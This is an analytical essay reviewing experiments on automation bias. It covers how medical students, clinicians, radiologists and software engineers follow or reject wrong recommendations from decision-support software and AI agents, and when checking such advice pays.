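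The second result is harder to interpret than the first because incorrect support always combined a missing alert with a false one. Some students may have overlooked the dangerous drug because the false alert drew their attention elsewhere. A system that omitted the needed alert without giving a false one might do less harm.

Neither interruptions nor longer, more complex cases made a significant difference to either kind of error. Lyell and colleagues suspect their complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, because students without decision support missed about half of the dangers in both.

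### How often support can be wrong before it does harm

In this experiment, half of the support was incorrect, and students made more errors with support than without it. Hospital software is usually right more than half the time. Readers can use the results to estimate how often support would have to be wrong before students made fewer errors without it.

Let *p* be the share of cases with incorrect support. Students miss 77.8% of the dangers in those cases and 8.3% in the others, compared with 49.1% without support. Support therefore increases omission errors when

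0.778 × *p* + 0.083 × (1 − *p*) > 0.491

which is true when *p* is above about 59%. The same calculation for commission errors gives a threshold of only 3.6%. For the two kinds of error added together, it gives 33%.

A system could thus be wrong in more than half of cases and still help students catch dangerous drugs. But if it were wrong in more than about one case in 28, students would withhold more necessary drugs than they would on their own. The second threshold is uncertain because it depends on the small difference between 7.4% and 5.3%, which could be due to chance. If correct alerts don't prevent commission errors, any false alerts will increase them. The combined threshold also counts every error equally, although withholding a painkiller for a day is much less serious than giving a potentially lethal drug.

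The calculation also assumes that every case contains one real danger. Most prescriptions contain none, so correct alerts have fewer chances to help, while a false alert can appear on any prescription. If only one case in ten contained a danger and the students otherwise behaved the same way, the combined threshold would fall from 33% to about 9%.

The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whatever *p* is. This is unlikely, because automation bias tends to increase with a system's accuracy. A doctor who had seen hundreds of correct alerts might follow a false one even more readily than the students did, which would lower the thresholds. The calculation therefore becomes less reliable as the error rate falls from the 50% that the students experienced toward the low rates that a hospital would hope for.

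The assumption of one real problem per case fits outages better than prescriptions, because an outage always has a fault to find. *KRCA* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the agent correctly identified both the failing service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents.

That 18% is below 33% shouldn't reassure engineers much. A student who prescribes a dangerous drug in a simulation never finds out, but an engineer who follows a wrong diagnosis still has an outage and has to keep looking, so the main harm is lost time. Before Kuaishou introduced the agent, locating a cause took about 52 minutes on average. If engineers followed every diagnosis, the agent would save time overall unless a wrong diagnosis wasted more than about four and a half times as many minutes as a right one saved.

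### What specialists do with wrong advice

Specialists might resist wrong advice better than medical students, who have little practice at prescribing. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

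When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

These numbers don't show how much of the drop was due to the advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out that the researchers did not test how the radiologists would have done without it. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder to rate anyway.

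*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The result for very experienced readers is encouraging, but 30 readings are too few to show that wrong marks don't influence experts.

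An AI's omissions can also mislead radiologists. In another mammography experiment, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw what appeared to be an AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with doses far too high or far too low. The doctor could then revise their own doses, and had to say whether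 they would stop the AI's recommended doses if they were about to be given automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The researchers' figure rises to 92% when they include cases where the doctor let the recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have prevented the mistake if a senior colleague was available. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to persuade the doctor to accept the recommendation. Only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

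Some doctors may have been influenced by advice that they would have stopped. They changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's dose. The size of the change, as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

### Two opposite results

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) ran the most recent of these experiments, and its results were among the less reassuring. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, they recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online survey panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation generated by a language model, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants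 learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points.

The 68 participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They did notice some difference, since they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for other differences, but they often accepted them anyway. The feedback doesn't seem to have helped much. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 participants (41%) accepted it. That is lower than the 50% average for all wrong recommendations, although the cases differed too much for a fair comparison.

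This was a pilot study, and nobody checked that the participants were nurses and physicians. The nurses were also judging diagnoses, which is not usually their job. Choudhury and colleagues say they did not mean to test independent diagnostic skill. The result may apply better to people who receive advice outside their expertise than to clinicians in general.

Dermatologists behaved very differently in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After seeing an AI's rating of each lesion, they could change their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

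This experiment recorded dermatologists' answers before they saw the advice, so it shows what the advice changed. When dermatologists began with the right answer and got wrong advice, they gave up the right answer in only 82 of 569 cases (14%). When they began with a wrong answer and got right advice, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

Looking only at final answers can make automation bias seem more serious than it is. After wrong advice, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), but 543 of those answers had been wrong before the advice appeared. The images with wrong advice were harder. Dermatologists' first answers were right in 51% of those cases, compared with 67% of the others. A similar difference in difficulty could explain part of the drop in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

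### Why the results differ

The table gives the rates from the four experiments that let us compare both kinds of mistake. The rates measure somewhat different things. In particular, the dermatologists' figures cover only cases in which the advice disagreed with their first answer, while the other figures cover all the advice of each kind.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
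|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students prescribing drugs | 50% | 64% | 8% |
| Nurses and physicians judging written cases | 52% | 50% | 16% |
| Intensive care doctors choosing doses | 33% | 17% | 29% |
| Dermatologists classifying images | 21% | 14% | 90% |

Expertise probably explains much of the difference. The intensive care doctors and the dermatologists were doing their usual kind of work, while the students were beginners and most of the nurses were working outside their role. In both radiology experiments with results by experience level, wrong advice also had less effect on more experienced participants.

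Some kinds of error are also easier to spot than others. An intensive care doctor can immediately recognise an extreme dose as dangerous, but a false warning about a drug interaction looks just like a true one, and the students had to consult a reference to tell them apart. The unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most specialists, so the 83% who stopped them might have missed a subtler mistake.

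The procedure may also have helped the intensive care doctors and the dermatologists resist wrong advice. Both groups had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and the intensive care doctors were then asked directly about stopping it. Few clinical systems require either step. These two groups were also more expert than the others, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of expertise.

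None of these experiments involved real patients, and in all of them the recommendations were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. People may be less careful when nobody can get hurt, so the results could overstate how often doctors follow wrong recommendations. But people who have just seen several bad recommendations may also be unusually suspicious, so the results could understate how often a doctor would follow a wrong recommendation from a system that is usually right.

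*Black Box Warning* cites a study from actual care, in which a computer had wrongly read ECGs as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to needless drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. The acceptance rate is well below those of the students and the nurses.

A system can do good overall even if people often follow its wrong advice, as long as it is seldom wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. An earlier analysis of about 80,000 of these women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. Experiments in which 30% or 50% of the advice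 is wrong are designed to test how people respond to errors, and they provide little evidence about whether a good system is worth using.

### Rejecting right advice

The dermatologists were so cautious that the AI's help raised their accuracy by only one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%. If they had adopted all of its ratings, they would have been right 79% of the time. The scoring exaggerates this gap a little, because the researchers counted marks near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a doubtful dermatologist who moved slightly towards the right answer often got no credit.

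Right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about three percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about seven. At those rates, the AI would have done more harm than good if it had been wrong in more than about 31% of cases. This is close to the students' combined threshold of 33%, even though the students followed nearly all the advice and the dermatologists followed almost none. The match is partly luck, but it shows that ignoring most advice doesn't make an unreliable system safe to use, because it removes most of the benefit along with most of the harm.

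The intensive care doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

In a randomised trial of 50 physicians diagnosing written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model scored 92% by itself. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) mentions another trial, in which the model improved physicians' performance on treatment decisions, but physicians with the model still did no better than the model alone.

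Goh and colleagues, however, found that physicians were willing to change their first opinion. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, answered four questions, and could change each answer after getting GPT-4's advice. They were split into two groups, which saw different actors playing the same patient. One group's average score rose from 47% to 65%, and the other's rose from 63% to 80%. On the first question, about where to send the patient, only 12% had chosen the right answer at the start.

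No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. All the questions were also about a single patient. Still, the physicians were clearly willing to change their minds. For the first two questions, the researchers showed everyone a prepared answer from the model, but physicians who have to decide what to ask, and when, may never get the advice that would have corrected them.

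Being willing to change one's mind is useful only if the advice is good. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in using AI. For engineers, the risk of rejecting good advice grows as agents improve. If engineers at Kuaishou treated an agent that is right 82% of the time as the dermatologists treated theirs, they would lose most of its potential benefit.

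### Programmers and wrong suggestions

Much of the early research on programmers concerned security, because insecure code often works well until someone attacks it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, in which people with an assistant often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

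*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment closer to clinical decision support, in which 29 developers reviewed code either alone or with a review written by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but an acceptance rate does not measure how well they told valid issues from invalid ones.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that developers found more minor issues with an automated review than without one, but they found no more serious issues and saved no time. The review also changed which parts of the code they paid attention to. Reviewers who concentrate on what the AI has marked could miss a serious fault elsewhere, but the experiment did not show that developers found fewer serious issues.

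*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which 44 professional developers wrote code that used security functions, both with and without GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The researchers had told the developers that their code would be assessed for security, yet only a few considered security when using Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

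Every developer also failed that strict standard without Copilot, so the experiment cannot show that bad advice makes more people fail. It does suggest that being able to run the code, the programmer's main advantage over the doctor, helps little in finding security flaws.

In everyday work, programmers accept some wrong suggestions and reject others. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, all but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most said it had happened more than once or twice. Those who said they read the code carefully reported this less often. But even a careful person who accepts thousands of suggestions will eventually accept a bad one, so the survey is almost no help in estimating how often people accept wrong suggestions.

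*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classified 114 developer replies to agents' code review comments as accepting the comment and 67 as rejecting it because it was incorrect. In one case, an agent warned that a change had removed setup steps and would break the build, and the developer answered that those steps had never existed. Developers evidently catch some wrong comments, but any wrong comment that a developer believed would be counted among the 114 acceptances.

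This evidence makes it very likely that engineers, like clinicians, will sometimes act on a wrong recommendation that they would not have reached alone, as a Meta employee did when following an agent's answer on an internal forum. The evidence doesn't establish how often this will happen. The share of wrong advice that clinicians followed ranged from 14% to 64%, and there is no good reason to choose one of those numbers for engineers.

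An experienced engineer will probably reject an obviously destructive command, much as an intensive care doctor would reject an extreme dose. A newcomer given a plausible but wrong diagnosis of an unfamiliar system is more like a medical student shown a false alert, and is more likely to accept it. Automatic tests should catch some wrong fixes, but when a fault has no visible symptom, there is no reason to expect engineers to do better than clinicians.

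Measuring how often engineers follow wrong recommendations would require giving some engineers recommendations known to be wrong and comparing them with engineers who get none. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes a similar experiment with insecure code. It divided 30 professional developers into three groups of ten, one with a tool that completed code, one with a tool that generated it, and one with no tool. Groups of ten can reveal a large difference but are too small to estimate a rate precisely. If five out of ten developers accepted a planted flaw, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 100 developers.

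## Why wrong recommendations go unchecked

There are four common explanations for why people act on wrong advice they could have checked. They may look up less information once they have the advice, or they may see contradicting information without taking it in. They may feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision. Or checking may take more effort than it seems worth.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people look up too little, most errors should come from those who never opened the relevant source. If they look without taking it in, many errors should also come from those who did open it. If they check less because they share responsibility with a machine, they should check more once they learn that they alone are accountable for the result. If the effort of checking puts them off, wrong advice should do the most harm where checking is laborious and little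 where a glance is enough.

### Looking less, and looking without seeing

The prescribing experiment with 120 medical students helps test the first two explanations, because the software logged which drug references each student opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these logs in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. In cases where students opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references without decision support, 26.6% when the support was incorrect and 18.2% when it was correct. Some of this reduction is legitimate, since an alert that names the dangerous drug leaves less to search for.

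The system's failure to flag a dangerous drug also made students less likely to open the drug's reference entry, and those who didn't open it were more likely to prescribe the drug. Similarly, when the system gave a false alert, students who skipped the flagged drug's entry were more likely to withhold the drug. Students who overrode a false alert often gave the reference as their reason, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. One wrote that the drug information listed no interaction.

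But students often opened the right entry and still made the wrong decision. Almost 46% of those who consulted the entry contradicting a false alert withheld the drug anyway. Among students who opened the entry describing a danger, 35% still missed the danger without decision support, and 46% missed it with incorrect support. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this "looking but not seeing". The students without support had no advice to mislead them, so much of the failure must come from the difficulty of the task. Only the difference of about 11 points could be an effect of the software.

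People also differ in how much they check. Students who acted on a false alert had spent 23.6% of their time in the references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reading less very likely caused the errors. However, nobody assigned students to read more or less, so weaker students may have both read less and made more mistakes.

### Sharing responsibility with the machine

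There is less evidence for shared responsibility. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students did simulated aviation tasks. The researchers told the students that the automated aid could fail but that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Skitka and colleagues attributed this to reduced vigilance, but students who regarded the aid as a colleague in charge of that part of the job would have behaved in much the same way.

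*Check the box!* reports a more direct test, in which people selected job applicants with the help of an AI system. The researchers warned one group that the system made errors and told another that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, the group told it was responsible spent 55 seconds on a set of detail pages and clicked 14.5 times there, compared with 48 seconds and 12.5 clicks in the control group. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The group warned about errors spent 74 seconds on those pages and clicked 22 times, but it also spent much less time than the control group on the main pages.

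Reminding people of their responsibility seems to have done little. This counts somewhat against the explanation that people don't check recommendations because they don't feel responsible enough, though an instruction in an experiment may not change how responsible anyone feels.

### The cost of checking

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed published studies to test the long-held belief among human factors researchers that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. They found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. In all 40, participants could have done the task by hand and could have checked whether the automation was right. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, which is roughly the time and effort needed to check a recommendation independently.

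Researchers have found automation bias even among people who had only one task. The task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the automation was complex. Someone watching a single gauge with a marked danger zone can tell at a glance whether an alarm has failed to sound. A doctor who wants to check a computer's reading of an ECG has to interpret the trace, which is most of the work the computer was supposed to save. Doing several tasks at once would then matter because the effort of checking adds up.

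The review can't prove this, because the experiments it compares differ in many other ways. Few of the 40 studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the automation than without it.

The prescribing experiment did not confirm the idea. The complex cases contained 17 pieces of information and the simple ones six, but with incorrect support, students missed the danger in 75% of the complex cases and 79% of the simple ones. They followed the false alert in 64% and 69%, respectively. The researchers suggest that interruptions had no effect because the half-finished orders on the screen reminded students where they had stopped.

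Later analyses of the same experiment make these results more puzzling. The students found the complex cases more demanding and spent only 19.5% of their time in the references, compared with 33.6% in the simple cases, yet they made no more errors. The students who missed dangers also had a lower cognitive load (the task took less of their mental effort) than those who caught them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overload caused the errors.

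The cognitive load result is easier to understand if checking causes some of the load. Students who read the references work harder than those who take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. In that case, low load is a sign that a student has avoided the work of checking.

The drop in reading time is also smaller than it looks. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, so the percentages work out to about 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 in a complex one. This estimate is rough because the percentages leave out cases in which students opened no reference. But it suggests that students spent about a minute checking in either kind of case. They were also about equally likely in both to open the entry that mattered.

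The complex cases did not make a false alert any harder to check. The alert linked directly to the flagged drug's entry, which was all the student had to read whether the patient was taking three drugs or eight. If the effort of checking is what matters, commission errors should have stayed about the same, and they did. Omission errors are harder to explain, because finding an unflagged danger means checking every drug on the list. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple cases were complex enough to produce automation bias. Students missed so many dangers in those cases that the number had limited room to rise.

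Bailey and Scerbo's experiment, which the 2017 paper contrasts with its own, did find an effect of complexity. People watched for system failures either on gauges with marked danger zones or on a display of raw numbers whose limits they had to remember, and they did worse with the numbers. The numbers made each check harder, whereas the complex prescribing cases mostly added more things to check.

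A better test would keep the patients the same and vary only the effort of checking. For example, the drug reference could be one click away for some students and in a separate program for others. If the second group followed no more false alerts than the first, the effort of checking would be a poor explanation for why students follow them.

### Why unmarked areas look safe

Omission errors are easiest to study in mammography, where computer-aided detection software marks areas of a breast image that might show cancer. The person reading the image is supposed to examine it first, then look at the marks and go back to anything they missed. The software is meant only to draw attention to features, and the reader decides whether they are suspicious. But when the software marks some areas, the reader may assume the unmarked ones are safe.

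In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues showed 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed. The software had put no marks on nine of the 30 cancer cases and had marked 11 only in the wrong places.

The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. The researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they recruited 19 other readers to look at the same mammograms without the software. These readers recalled 68%.

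| Women with cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks (9) | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. After six experienced readers reviewed them, the researchers set aside six cases. For the remaining unmarked cancers, the recall rate was 33% with the software and 54% without it.

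The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. However, 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so the readers with the software are unlikely to owe their lower score to a lack of qualifications. They were also less likely to recall healthy women whose images had no marks. They seem to have become more willing to clear an unmarked image, whether or not the woman had cancer.

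Marks may also draw the eye away from the rest of the image, but that can't explain the largest drop, which was on images with no marks at all. Readers must have treated the absence of marks as information. The marks themselves might still explain the misses on images where they were in the wrong places. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) points out that bright marks capture attention and can also cover tissue that would help the reader.

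According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers could have relied on the absence of software marks in two ways. Some may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly. Others may have noticed something ambiguous but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. This second group would make omission errors despite looking carefully.

Relying on the absence of marks was reasonable, given what the readers had seen before. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the same software. In the three sets of images from that trial, between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, a third were, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

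The earlier trial, in which 50 readers examined 180 cases (60 of them cancers) with and without the software, found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in the average. They estimated that, with the software, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal cases found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

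This second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the data, and readers who score best on one occasion tend to do a little worse on another by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this problem and thought it had little influence. An experiment on writing, described in the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, had a similar result. Errors that spelling and grammar checkers missed did more damage to the work of skilled writers than to the work of less skilled writers.

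A missing mark can do harm only if the reader would otherwise have found the cancer, and on the hardest images it is mainly the best readers who would have. Wrong ratings, however, misled the most experienced radiologists least in the mammography experiment. Experience may therefore help people resist a bad suggestion but not help them when a suggestion is missing.

Software that misses many cancers can still help radiologists find more of them. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancers appeared after a screening had found nothing. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31, yet it raised the share of cancers the radiologists identified from 32.2% to 42.1%. It also raised the share of healthy women they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software in the experiment by Alberdi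 and colleagues missed two-thirds of the cancers, so it had fewer chances to help.

### When checking pays

Even for a careful person, it isn't worth checking everything. Let *w* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *H* the harm avoided by finding it and *C* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*w* × *d* × *H* > *C*

The table applies this to two recommendations from an agent. All the numbers are invented, and both harm and cost are in working time.

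| | Reversible code change with tests | Access-rights change without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is wrong (*w*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance a check finds the error (*d*) | 80% | 50% |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | 1 hour | 200 hours |
| Cost of checking (*C*) | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Expected saving (*w* × *d* × *H*) | 4.8 minutes | 10 hours |

Both checks are worthwhile. The access-rights check costs 40 times as much as running the tests, but it is the better investment because it saves 15 times its cost on average, while the tests save about five times theirs.

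Once the code has passed its tests, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 2%. If the engineer then spent 15 minutes reading the code and found half of the remaining errors, that would save about 40 seconds on average, far less time than the reading took. This calculation holds only if the errors that get past the tests are no worse than the ones the tests catch. A security flaw can pass every test and do far more damage than the loss of an hour's work.

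A long run of good advice makes checking seem less worthwhile, even though the harm from an error stays the same, at 200 hours in this example. Suppose an engineer estimates *w*, the chance that the next recommendation is wrong, with a standard rule that gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* good ones in a row. The tests stop being worthwhile when *w* falls below 1 in 48, which happens after 47 good recommendations, and the access-rights check when it falls below 1 in 150, after 149.

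This would be sensible if the agent had become that reliable. But a wrong access-rights change usually causes no visible trouble, so an engineer who doesn't check will count it as a good one. If the agent is still wrong 10% of the time, about 15 of those 149 recommendations were mistakes. An engineer who had checked them all would have found seven or eight of these mistakes and had good reason to keep checking. With the code change, failing tests would have shown the engineer automatically that the agent was still making mistakes.

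*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that operators with a heavy workload may stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on what they concluded earlier. The experiment did not test this, since its participants had no task other than classifying vessels. If it is true, a busy on-call engineer might keep trusting an agent for weeks after a model change made its advice worse.

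The other explanations fit the same formula. People who look without seeing have a low *d*, so they get less from each check. People who share responsibility with the machine count only part of *H*. If an engineer considered only a tenth of the 200 hours their own problem, the access-rights check would stop seeming worthwhile after 14 good recommendations. Several of the explanations could therefore apply to the same person.

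### How engineers check

Besides running tests, engineers can make checking easier by trying a command in a staging environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use. They can also use logs to confirm a diagnosis, particularly if the agent's message includes the log's name and the time to look at.

These tools help much less with a plausible fix to an unfamiliar system. An engineer who doesn't know what the logs normally look like has to find out before they can recognise anything unusual, so the check takes more work and is less likely to succeed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers.

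He and colleagues studied how checking changes when the amount of AI-written code grows quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

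The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comments | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Almost all of the drop in human review was therefore in reviews with comments. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold, since their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled.

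Developers did not have to undo more changes after merging them, even though less checking might be expected to let more faults through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise among developers after they started using AI. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next one or two weeks than with a new feature.

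This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, AI-written code may have had fewer faults to begin with, or human comments may seldom have prevented the kind of fault that leads to a revert. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Reverts also miss many problems, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. An undiscovered security flaw doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on outages or customer-reported defects, but they found that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer had grown 1.8 times. Some of those fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, but others may have dealt with old bugs that developers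 finally had time for.

Earlier research on maintainability, which He and colleagues summarise, is mixed. Some researchers found that AI-generated code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) or weakens developers' understanding of their own code. But in one controlled experiment, developers who later extended code written with AI help were at no disadvantage.

An approval without comments does not prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those written by AI received about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Reviewers at this company do not seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code.

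The study did not measure how people respond when an AI reviewer finds nothing. With automated reviews on 84% of pull requests, a human reviewer will often open a change that the AI has already examined without comment. That change is like an unmarked mammogram. The reviewer may read it less closely, or may notice a missing permission check and assume that the AI would have flagged it if it mattered. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, without requiring a person to look at them.

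To test whether its reviewers mistake an AI reviewer's lack of comments for approval, a company could plant the same faults in two sets of changes. Reviewers would see that an AI had examined the first set and left no comments, but they would see no AI review of the second. If they found fewer of the faults in the first set, they would be making this mistake.

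## What override rates show

Medical students followed most of the false alerts in an experiment, but doctors at work reject most of the drug alerts they receive. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published override rates for warnings that two drugs may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and the rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

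An override rate of 80% could mean that doctors are ignoring valid safety warnings, or that most of the warnings are false and doctors are right to dismiss them. O'Sullivan and colleagues could not settle the question in their review, a preprint from November 2025. Of the 44 studies they included, 25 reported how clinicians responded to alerts and only five measured what happened to patients. The figures for inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

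### Why most overrides can be correct

How many alerts a good doctor should override depends on the PPV, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Sensitivity, specificity, and the base rate together determine the PPV. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert, specificity is the share of safe orders that don't, and the base rate is the share of all orders that are dangerous.

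True alerts make up a fraction of all orders equal to sensitivity × base rate. False alerts make up a fraction equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). The PPV is the share of true alerts in the total:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, 100 of them dangerous, and the alert has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It appears for 90 of the dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, so the PPV is about 8%, and a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 92% of them.

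| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | PPV | Correct override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% | 48% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Catching every dangerous order would hardly change the correct override rate, because false alerts would still far outnumber true ones. Cutting false alerts by 90% would lower the rate to about 50%, as would limiting the alert to a group of patients in which one order in ten is dangerous.

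Some hospitals have override rates close to the one in the example. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where 92,272 orders triggered 7,098 interaction alerts and doctors overrode 92% of them. In the sample from the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, close to the 92.7% that it would have been correct to override.

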